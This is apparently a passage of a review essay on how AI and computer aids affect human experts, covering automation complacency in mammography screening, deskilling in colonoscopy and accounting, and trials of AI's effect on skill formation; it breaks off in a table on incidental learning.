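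Early estimates of CAD's benefit did not account for complacency. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) describes one method that compared the cancers CAD marked with those that radiologists had judged worth acting on without it. The difference measures CAD's benefit only if radiologists read as carefully with the software as without it. The product's labelling also stated that, with proper use, the potential for missed lesions "is not increased over routine screening mammography".

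Two large American studies of CAD in everyday screening, by Fenton and colleagues in 2007 and Lehman and colleagues in 2015, found little or no benefit. In the earlier study, centres that adopted CAD also recalled more healthy women for further tests. Neither study randomised women or radiologists, so other differences could have hidden a modest gain.

An average effect near zero can also combine a gain on some cancers with a loss on others. The trade publication Patient Care describes a study that separated cancers by whether CAD had marked them. Among cancers diagnosed within a year, doctors found barely more of the marked ones with CAD (83.1%) than without it (82.7%). They found 37.4% of the unmarked ones without CAD and only 30.1% with it. The unmarked cancers were clearly harder for doctors to find even without CAD, and the detection rate fell by about another seven points when they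 used it.

Alberdi and colleagues looked for the same loss by building a test set with an unusual number of CAD failures. The set had 60 cases, including 30 cancers, and CAD had failed to mark the tumour in 20 of those cancers. Twenty film readers who had already used the software in a British trial judged the cases with CAD. The researchers made the set resemble the trial's so that the readers wouldn't notice that the software was less reliable and adjust. The readers found only 52% of the cancers.

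That figure surprised the researchers. They had planned no comparison group, but they then recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD. This group found significantly more cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers that CAD had failed to mark. The researchers had not assigned readers to the groups at random, so the second group may have been better readers. They had told the CAD readers to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, so if CAD caused the gap, that instruction was not enough to prevent it.

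Povyakalo and colleagues reanalyzed the original British trial to find out which readers CAD helped. Fifty readers, 30 of them radiologists, had each read 180 mammograms with and without CAD, and the average effect on accuracy was not significant. Povyakalo and colleagues scored each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it unaided. They also scored each reader's discriminating ability as sensitivity + specificity − 1, using their unaided readings. A reader who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The readers in the trial scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

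For the 44 less discriminating readers, computer-aided detection (CAD) raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, most of which it had marked. That is about 32 more detections in 1,980 readings. For the six most discriminating readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer detections in 90 readings.

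The second result depends on six people, and the researchers set the cutoffs after seeing the data. Choosing the best readers by their unaided scores also selects some who were lucky that day and would have done worse next time with or without CAD. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence, because discriminating ability was not significantly correlated with sensitivity in the unaided readings. If they are right, an aid that misses difficult cancers harms the performance of good readers most, because they would have found those cancers without it.

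### Where readers look with modern AI

Eye tracking can show more directly whether people search less. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds on the region of a tumour instead of 4.4. Average reading time was about 30 seconds either way.

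The radiologists therefore moved their attention towards suspicious areas without spending less time overall. This raised their accuracy from 0.93 to 0.97 on a standard measure that combines sensitivity and specificity, where 1 is perfect. A narrower search is efficient when the software marks the right places, but it risks missing a tumour in an unmarked part of the breast, and an average over all the cases can't show how often that happened.

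In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) report eye-tracking measurements from the ten British screening readers who found far fewer of the cancers missed by AI when they read with it than when they read without it. On those cases, the readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6% is consistent with complacency, but it looks too small to explain why detections fell by almost half.

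Some readers may have looked straight at the tumour but taken the missing software mark as a sign that it wasn't cancer. That error would be closer to anchoring than to complacency. Readers' attention can also drift while their eyes stay in the right place, which a camera would not detect. In either case, making readers look for longer might not help them find the cancers they missed.

The same readers did better with AI on healthy scans that it had wrongly marked. They correctly cleared 21% of these scans without AI and 39% with it, so the false marks did not increase commission errors overall. However, every reader did the unaided round first and the AI round six weeks later, so some changes could reflect practice.

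Readers may even be more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used mammograms from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers, given a first opinion from either AI or another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first, partly because this system gave more false alarms than the human first readers did.

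### The MASAI trial

These experiments measure how readers respond to particular errors, usually in test sets with far more errors than a clinic would see. A randomised trial in ordinary screening can test whether AI-supported screening as a whole finds more cancers. The largest such trial is MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists.

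*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the radiologists used the software. Examinations with a risk score from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the AI group, went to two. The radiologist could see the risk score from the start, but marks on the image stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. The software also labelled the riskiest examinations "extra-high risk", and radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

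*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results on interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
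| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44.2% fewer readings. Interval cancers matter most for complacency, because a cancer that the software scored low and a radiologist missed would often be diagnosed between screenings. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, which Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reports as a reduction. But the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did.

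The size of the gain is harder to interpret than it appears from the trial's sensitivity figures. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the interval cancer rates correspond to only about 11 fewer in the following two years (about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other). In total, the AI group had about 420 cancers and the other group about 355, although random assignment should have produced two groups with similar numbers of tumours.

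Some of the others would probably have been found later, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis. Chance may account for some. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them raises the measured sensitivity but exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts, which raise the most concern about overtreatment. But cases of the least aggressive grade of invasive cancer rose from 67 to 100. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

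### How the system can improve while readers check less

A screening programme can gain more from the software's detections than it loses from complacency. Suppose 100 women have cancer and two radiologists working without AI together find 74 of them. AI marks 90 of the cancers, and a single radiologist using it recalls 78 of those women. Of the 10 cancers the AI misses, this radiologist would have found five without it but finds only two with it. The programme now finds 80 cancers, six more than the two radiologists found, but it would have found 83 if the radiologist had checked the unmarked scans as carefully as without AI.

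MASAI's design may have kept that loss small, because readers looked at the images before they saw the marks, so at least part of their search was unaided. Hernström and colleagues also used the prevalence effect deliberately. They wanted radiologists to know from the risk score how likely cancer was, so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The drawback is that when a scan with cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads it, and that radiologist is less suspicious.

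The radiologists often overruled the software's strongest warnings. Of the 655 examinations labelled extra-high risk, they recalled 38.9%, or about 255, and did not recall about 400. This is evidence against wholesale commission errors, but it doesn't show whether the radiologists made omission errors, missing cancers because the software scored them low. Testing that would require comparing how well the same radiologists found low-scored cancers with and without the software, which MASAI did not do.

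Radiologists' habits may also have changed during the trial. The AI group had about 20% more cancers detected than the control group among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have grown used to the software and come to trust it more. Growing trust could at first help them act on the software's correct marks and later lead them to search less. Recruitment lasted about 20 months, so MASAI offers little evidence about habits that take years to form.

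Colonoscopy trials found similar benefits from software that marks growths on live video. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In a second, of 1,058 patients, the share was 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in these tasks because a doctor can check a flagged spot quickly. Such checks guard only against commission errors, because a doctor would need to do a full search to catch a growth that the software failed to flag.

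Another way to protect the human search is to hide the AI's results from readers while they look. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output. The AI acted as a third reader and could send a case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Because the radiologists never saw the AI's marks, they could not become complacent about them, but this version did not reduce the number of readings they did.

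Screening programmes under pressure to save time may instead remove the human reader from low-risk cases. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a retrospective study of 30,724 examinations in Norway. It estimated that sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used data from the British health service to simulate replacing the second reader with Google's AI. In the simulation, reading time fell by 32% and cancer detection rose by 17.7%.

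Both estimates rely on readings by radiologists who had not seen the AI's output. Like the early CAD estimates, they therefore don't measure whether the remaining readers check less once they know that AI is reading too. According to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*, randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. Several Swedish and Danish programmes have already adopted AI, largely because they are short of staff.

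## Loss of skill in experienced reviewers

A fall in radiologists' unaided results doesn't prove that they have lost skill, because complacency can also make them find fewer cancers when the software is off. A complacent radiologist can usually search the next scan properly if prompted, but one who has lost the skill can't, however hard they try. The main clinical study of deskilling, from the four Polish endoscopy centres, doesn't settle whether skill was lost. A Finnish accounting firm is a clearer case, because its staff no longer knew that one step of their work existed.

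### How a practised skill fades

People keep a skill by using it and being corrected. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on clinical expertise in precision medicine, describes the usual view that clinicians who delegate a task to software get fewer chances to repeat it, have their mistakes corrected and consolidate what they know.

Reviewers who use AI assistance can lose chances to learn from their own mistakes, and this loss is easy to overlook. Suppose a radiologist working alone judges a shadow harmless, and a later biopsy shows cancer. The radiologist learns from the mistake. If software had marked the shadow, the radiologist would have recalled the patient and never discovered that they would have missed the cancer alone.

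Habits of attention can change too. Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel lining when AI was on. They infer that endoscopists wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. An endoscopist who carries that habit into examinations without AI will miss growths they would recognise at once if they looked at them.

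Lower effort would produce the same result. An endoscopist who has grown used to the software's help may concentrate less, even on days when it is off. Researchers could separate effort from ability by raising the stakes, for example by telling reviewers that someone will check their unaided work. If their results recover immediately, they still have the skill. Timing also helps distinguish the two, since effort can change in a day, while an ability built over decades should take longer to fade and to rebuild.

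The remedy depends on why a reviewer's performance has declined. Reviewers who have lost an ability need practice with correction, while those who are trying less need a reason to try, and extra practice may do little for them. Reviewers whose search habits have changed probably need both, because they have to notice the habit before they can practise a better one.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

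Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used a trial already under way at four centres. AI that marks possible growths came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unaided colonoscopies with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its introduction, to give staff time to get used to it.

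The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

| | Examinations | With an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
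| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patient's age, sex and reason for the examination, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so the odds of finding something were 31% lower than before.

Even with AI on, the endoscopists' detection rate was three points lower than before the centres had the software, although that difference could be chance. Across all 1,382 later examinations, with and without AI, the rate was 24.0%, compared with 28.4% before. A commentary in the same journal, quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025), called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

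### Other explanations for the fall

A change in the patients may have affected the detection rate. Those in the later period were slightly younger (a median age of 59 rather than 62), which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for the recorded differences barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the adjustment could not fully account for differences in that reason.

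This concern is serious because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, partway through the later period. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. If the additional patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if skill had not changed.

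The results with AI on can't rule this out. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same device raised detection by about a fifth. A fifth more than 22.4% is about 27%, close to the 25.3% that the endoscopists achieved with AI. We would expect this result if the endoscopists had become worse and the software made up part of the loss, but also if they were as good as ever and their patients had fewer growths to find.

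The size of the fall varied greatly between centres. The later rates below come from subtracting each centre's earlier figures from its totals.

| Centre | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Without Centre 3, the overall rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that rates at the highest-scoring centres may have dropped partly through regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others. It would explain the overall fall only if the earlier rate for the four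 centres combined had been unusually high by chance.

Endoscopists found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, in the two periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), which also limits how much the fall matters for patients. Advanced adenomas are uncommon, so the study could have missed a modest change, but it found no sign that endoscopists began to overlook them.

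Doctors with decades of experience would not normally get much better or worse in a few months, so the short period makes ordinary changes in skill an unlikely explanation. For the same reason, it makes a true loss of ability less likely. The endoscopists also kept practising, doing 648 unaided diagnostic examinations in the later period. If their performance did fall, a change in effort or search habits would explain it better. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that endoscopists had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI.

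### Objections and contrary results

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter printed under the study's own title, accept the finding but dispute its meaning. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, they argue, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist might spend less time scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is missing or wrong. The study can't show whether anything improved in exchange. It didn't even record how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel.

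Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that the study understates the problem, because its main measure left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are harder to see than ordinary adenomas. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the loss could be larger for these lesions. They also described their work as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real. Sánchez, whose review found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in this study, suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation for the result.

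A Japanese study found no decline over a much longer period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms. The study analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, in patients matched on their characteristics. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, and the others stayed about the same.

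*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, described the result as reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the software. Endoscopists could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss caused by the software.

A letter published in February 2026, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, points to a less reassuring result in the same data. Endoscopists found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the rooms without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than double that in the rooms with AI. The letter attributes this to the software distracting endoscopists with trivial growths. But an invasive cancer is usually much easier to see than a small polyp, so a difference this large could also mean that the matching failed and sicker patients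 went to the rooms without AI.

The most direct test so far is a Norwegian trial. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced endoscopists, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of the six got worse and three got better.

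For the experienced group, the odds ratio comparing the period after AI with the period before was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely for these endoscopists, but the trial can't rule out a smaller one.

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. They suggest that the effect may fade once endoscopists stop using the software. Such fading would be easier to explain by effort or habit than by lost ability. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so he is well placed to compare them.

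Two other differences between the studies could matter as much. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it, and its sounds irritated some users, so these endoscopists may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm. If the Polish decline was mostly in small growths, as the steady number of advanced adenomas suggests, the Norwegian trial could have missed a similar decline.

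### The accountants who lost their software

The doctors in the colonoscopy studies still used the skills being studied some of the time. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes people at a Finnish accounting firm of nearly 1,000 employees who had almost completely stopped using theirs. The researchers gave a fuller account in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

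The task was managing fixed assets such as buildings, cars and machinery. A company spreads the cost of each asset over several years, a process called depreciation. The depreciation figures in its accounts can differ from those in its tax return, and the accountant has to track the gap from year to year. If nobody adjusts for the gap, it builds up and becomes hard to trace.

In 2008 the firm bought software that calculated the depreciation and produced finished tax reports. It worked so well that "you didn't have to think about anything at all", said one accountant with 15 years at the firm. As a precaution, the firm chose one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others. The software could also show how it reached its figures. But the accountants rarely opened that display, and one recalled not paying attention during the training. Another copied the software's suggested answers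 to the tax agency's questions.

In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that had no such function. The accountant responsible for training the others left soon afterwards, and the rest had to do the work in Excel. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had been allocating the depreciation differences, because the accountants hadn't known that the software did this or that anyone needed to. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker to correct the reports.

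Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a loop. People can make a burdensome task easier by mastering it, which is slow, or by handing it to software, which brings immediate relief. Once the software proves reliable, they stop following what it does, stop keeping up with the rules and stop checking its reports. Their skill fades, which makes the task harder to do by hand, so the software seems even more necessary.

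Management can make this loop worse. The firm was saving time and saw no errors, so it had no obvious reason to test its accountants or make training compulsory, and their knowledge faded further. Nothing in this process reveals the loss of skill while the software is running.

The accountants couldn't have solved the problem through more effort alone, because they couldn't perform a step they didn't know about. They recovered slowly. They studied old client files, tried to work out the software's method from its spreadsheets and read the tax rules. The firm ran workshops on example cases and made outside training mandatory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving.

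The case rests on interviews held after the event, and only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss. Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the software was introduced and had never learned the finer points, so part of the apparent loss was skill they had never acquired. The length of use is also uncertain, since the 2018 paper gives it as more than a decade and the 2023 paper as seven years.

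### The theory of technology dominance

Auditing researchers had predicted this kind of loss long before. In the 1980s, large professional firms expected expert systems, software built on specialists' knowledge, to cut costs and spread expertise. A decade later, the firms had largely abandoned these systems. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain the failure and to predict how such systems would affect the people who used them.

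The theory begins with reliance, which means building the aid's reasoning and output into one's own decision. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, restate its four conditions:

- **Experience.** Among people with low to moderate experience, the less experienced rely on the aid more.
- **Complexity.** People rely on the aid more when the task is harder.
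- **Familiarity.** Experienced people facing a complex task rely more on an aid they know well.
- **Cognitive fit.** They also rely more on an aid that approaches the problem as they would.

Arnold and Sutton expected the immediate effect of a decision aid to depend on how well it matched the user. A novice using an expert's tool would be at greater risk of making bad decisions, while an expert using a suitable tool would make better ones. But they expected continued use to deskill auditors in the area the aid covers, so an aid could improve an experienced auditor's decisions at first and still weaken their skill over the years. They also expected it to eventually slow the growth of the profession's knowledge.

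In their extension, Sutton and colleagues describe how experts who trust the aid stop taking part in the decisions it supports. They call the resulting break from practice a "skill lay-off" and argue that a long one leaves experts closer to novices and open to the same mistakes. This closely resembles what happened to the more experienced accountants in Finland.

Researchers have tested the conditions for reliance more thoroughly than the prediction of deskilling. A 2005 experiment by Hampton set out to test all four conditions together and supported three. It couldn't test the fourth, familiarity, because every participant reported being highly familiar with the aid.

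Some of the most relevant evidence on deskilling comes from audit firms, whose software differs in how tightly it controls the work. More restrictive systems lead auditors through set steps, while looser ones leave more of the planning to them. Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008) examined how the design of these systems related to what their long-term users knew. According to a summary by Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018), restrictive systems appeared to have hampered how accountants acquired and connected knowledge early in their careers. That is closer to failing to develop a skill than to losing one. Firms that choose restrictive software may also recruit and train people differently.

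In later work by Dowling and Leech (2014), experienced auditors found the software very restrictive and felt that it kept them from concentrating on the areas they would have chosen from their own knowledge. Sutton and colleagues compare their position to assembly-line work. These complaints show that the auditors still had judgment that the software prevented them from using. They don't show that the judgment had declined, though an auditor who can never act on it also gets no practice.

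Not every study of business software finds a loss of skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite one study of company-wide planning systems that found no deskilling, and another that found employees lost knowledge of the task but gained knowledge of the system. This trade could be harmless while the system works, but at the Finnish firm, knowing how to operate the old software was of little use once it was gone.

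### Whether the skill is worth keeping

People have given up many skills to machines without harm, and van de Sande and colleagues mention calculators as a precedent. Penttinen, who worked on the accounting study, argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that people must let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation at all, but sees a problem when they remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough.

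If detection is all that matters, there is a reasonable case for letting a skill fade. Suppose a hospital uses AI in 90% of its colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the endoscopists become six points worse in the other 10% of examinations, the hospital's overall rate still rises:

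**0.9 × 8.1 − 0.1 × 6 = 6.7 points**

The gain might be much smaller. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the unaided endoscopists in those trials had already lost skill from using AI, which would exaggerate its benefit. If those endoscopists had lost six points, AI would add only 2.1 points to their original rate, and the hospital's gain would fall to 0.9 × 2.1 − 0.1 × 6, or about 1.3 points. Patients would still be slightly better off on average if the software kept working as well as it did in the trials.

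Someone has to notice if the software fails, and whether that person needs the skill it replaces depends on what checking involves. Looking up a citation takes no special skill, but catching a growth that the software missed means searching the whole bowel, which requires the skill being replaced.

The accountants were somewhere in between. They could safely have left the arithmetic to the software, but they needed to know which steps a correct tax report requires. When the head of their unit asked one of them where some figures in a report came from, the accountant answered that they came from the software's report. An accountant in that position can sign the document without being able to tell whether anything is missing from it.

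Van de Sande and colleagues also cite autopilot as a precedent, but it supports their opponents at least as well. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. Pilots still need that skill to take over when the automation fails.

### Practising without the aid

As a remedy, clinicians most often propose periodic practice with the AI turned off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling it during routine work or in simulations, and tracking performance with and without AI separately. The European Society for Organ Transplantation makes a similar recommendation in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*. Researchers have yet to test whether reviewers who follow such a schedule keep their skills better than those who don't.

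The colonoscopy studies provide only indirect and mixed evidence on whether regular unaided work preserves skill. In the later period of the Polish study, AI was off in 47% of the examinations, far more unaided work than most proposals would require, yet unaided detection still fell. In Japan, where AI was in only half the rooms, unaided detection did not fall. If the fall in Poland was due to the endoscopists, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

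One reason may be that reviewers get little correction in ordinary unaided work. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma on a day without AI usually never finds out. Old cases with known answers would be better practice, because reviewers could see what they had missed and no patient would get a less thorough examination for the sake of a doctor's training. Radiologists can practise this way with archived scans, and the accounting firm did much the same with its workshops. Recorded colonoscopies could test whether a doctor recognises a growth, but not whether they would have moved the instrument far enough to see it.

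Practice cases could also help distinguish lost ability from lower effort, because people usually try hard when they know they are being tested. A reviewer who does well on these cases but badly in routine unaided work probably still has the skill and isn't fully using it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori suggest psychological nudges or techniques that force people to think through a decision, which may help that reviewer more than another practice session. A reviewer who does badly on both needs retraining.

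A hospital needs a long time to detect a loss of skill in one endoscopist from routine results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 820 unaided examinations by the same endoscopist before the change and another 820 after it. An endoscopist who does 100 unaided examinations a year would need more than eight years to complete the second set. The hospital can detect a loss much sooner with test cases, because it can choose only cases that contain something to find.

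## Skills that trainees never acquire

Two of the accountants at the Finnish firm had joined at about the time the software was introduced, so they had no earlier knowledge of the finer points to recover when managers removed it. Trainees who start work with a capable AI system may end up in the same position. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) calls this "never-skilling". It is harder to notice than deskilling because there is no record of the trainee's earlier unaided work for comparison.

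### Why good work can hide a failure to learn

People usually learn to make a judgment by attempting it, getting part of it wrong and finding out why. Residents lose the chance to do this when software marks a fracture before they have looked for it. The supervisor then sees a correct report and may not realise that the resident couldn't have found the fracture alone.

In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), the information scientist Kevin Crowston describes people who rely on AI for skills they never acquired as "basically borrowing skills from the AI". Their work can be good while they have its help.

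Trainees can also learn the aid's mistakes, which is a different problem from never learning a skill. Suppose the software tends to mark a harmless kind of cyst as suspicious. A resident who never learned to judge cysts will guess when the software is off, and will make errors in both directions. But a resident who learned what cancer looks like from the software's marks will confidently call the harmless cysts suspicious, even when the software is off. Practice with correction may be enough for the resident who guesses. The other resident has to unlearn the error, and until then can't catch it when the software makes it. A hospital could check for this by testing residents, without the software, on cases the software gets wrong. If they give the software's wrong answer more often than residents who trained without it, they have probably learned its mistake.

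### Anthropic's trial with programmers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic that compared what people produced with what they learned. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, including writing a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. Everyone could search the web and read the instructions. Half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

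The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about diagnosing errors in code. Programmers without AI had more practice at this, since they typically ran into three errors during the tasks, versus one in the AI group. They also ran into many more errors caused by misunderstanding Trio. Fixing an error like forgetting to make the program wait for an operation requires understanding how the library works, while a mistyped name takes seconds to fix and teaches little. Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown by question type in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

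They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
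| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been better or more motivated programmers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), another paper on AI and skill formation, also points out that the groups are tiny and that Shen and Tamkin did not formally test where the loss was concentrated.

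The people in the bottom row are the most interesting for expert review. They attempted the tasks and ran into errors, but had the assistant diagnose them, and they learned the least of anyone. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores. Both results suggest that people learn by working out the problem themselves, and that spending time on the task isn't enough.

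In both coding and professional review, someone has to find the errors in work that a machine may have produced, but people learn the two differently. A computer reports many programming errors within seconds, so a programmer working alone gets plenty of correction. A resident who misses a fracture gets no error message and may learn little from unaided practice unless a supervisor checks it. The trial also lasted about an hour, and most of the participants were experienced programmers picking up a new tool. They received a flat fee, were told to work fast, and had no further use for Trio. The result is good evidence that people can complete a task with AI and understand less of what they did. It doesn't show how much judgment a resident would lack after five years of training with AI.

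AI help doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had studied with an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

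But even an assistant intended for teaching can harm students' performance. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 American undergraduates in which access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in comparisons between sections of the same course. Students with the tutor also participated much less in the course's online activities, so it may have replaced work that taught them more.

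### Explanations without a recommendation

Researchers can control what an aid provides more easily than how people choose to use it. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) studied incidental learning, which is what people learn while trying to do something else. They showed people two meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Every participant answered three questions about each fact, the first without help, the second with some form of help, and the third without help again.

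Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved between the first question and the last:

**learning = (final accuracy − starting accuracy) / (1 − starting accuracy)**

Each of three experiments compared one form of AI help with the same two conditions. In one condition, people answered and then learned only whether they were right. In the other, they also received an explanation. Someone who went from 50% to 67% correct would score 0.34.

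| AI help | Learning with the AI help | Told only right or wrong | Told right or wrong, with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
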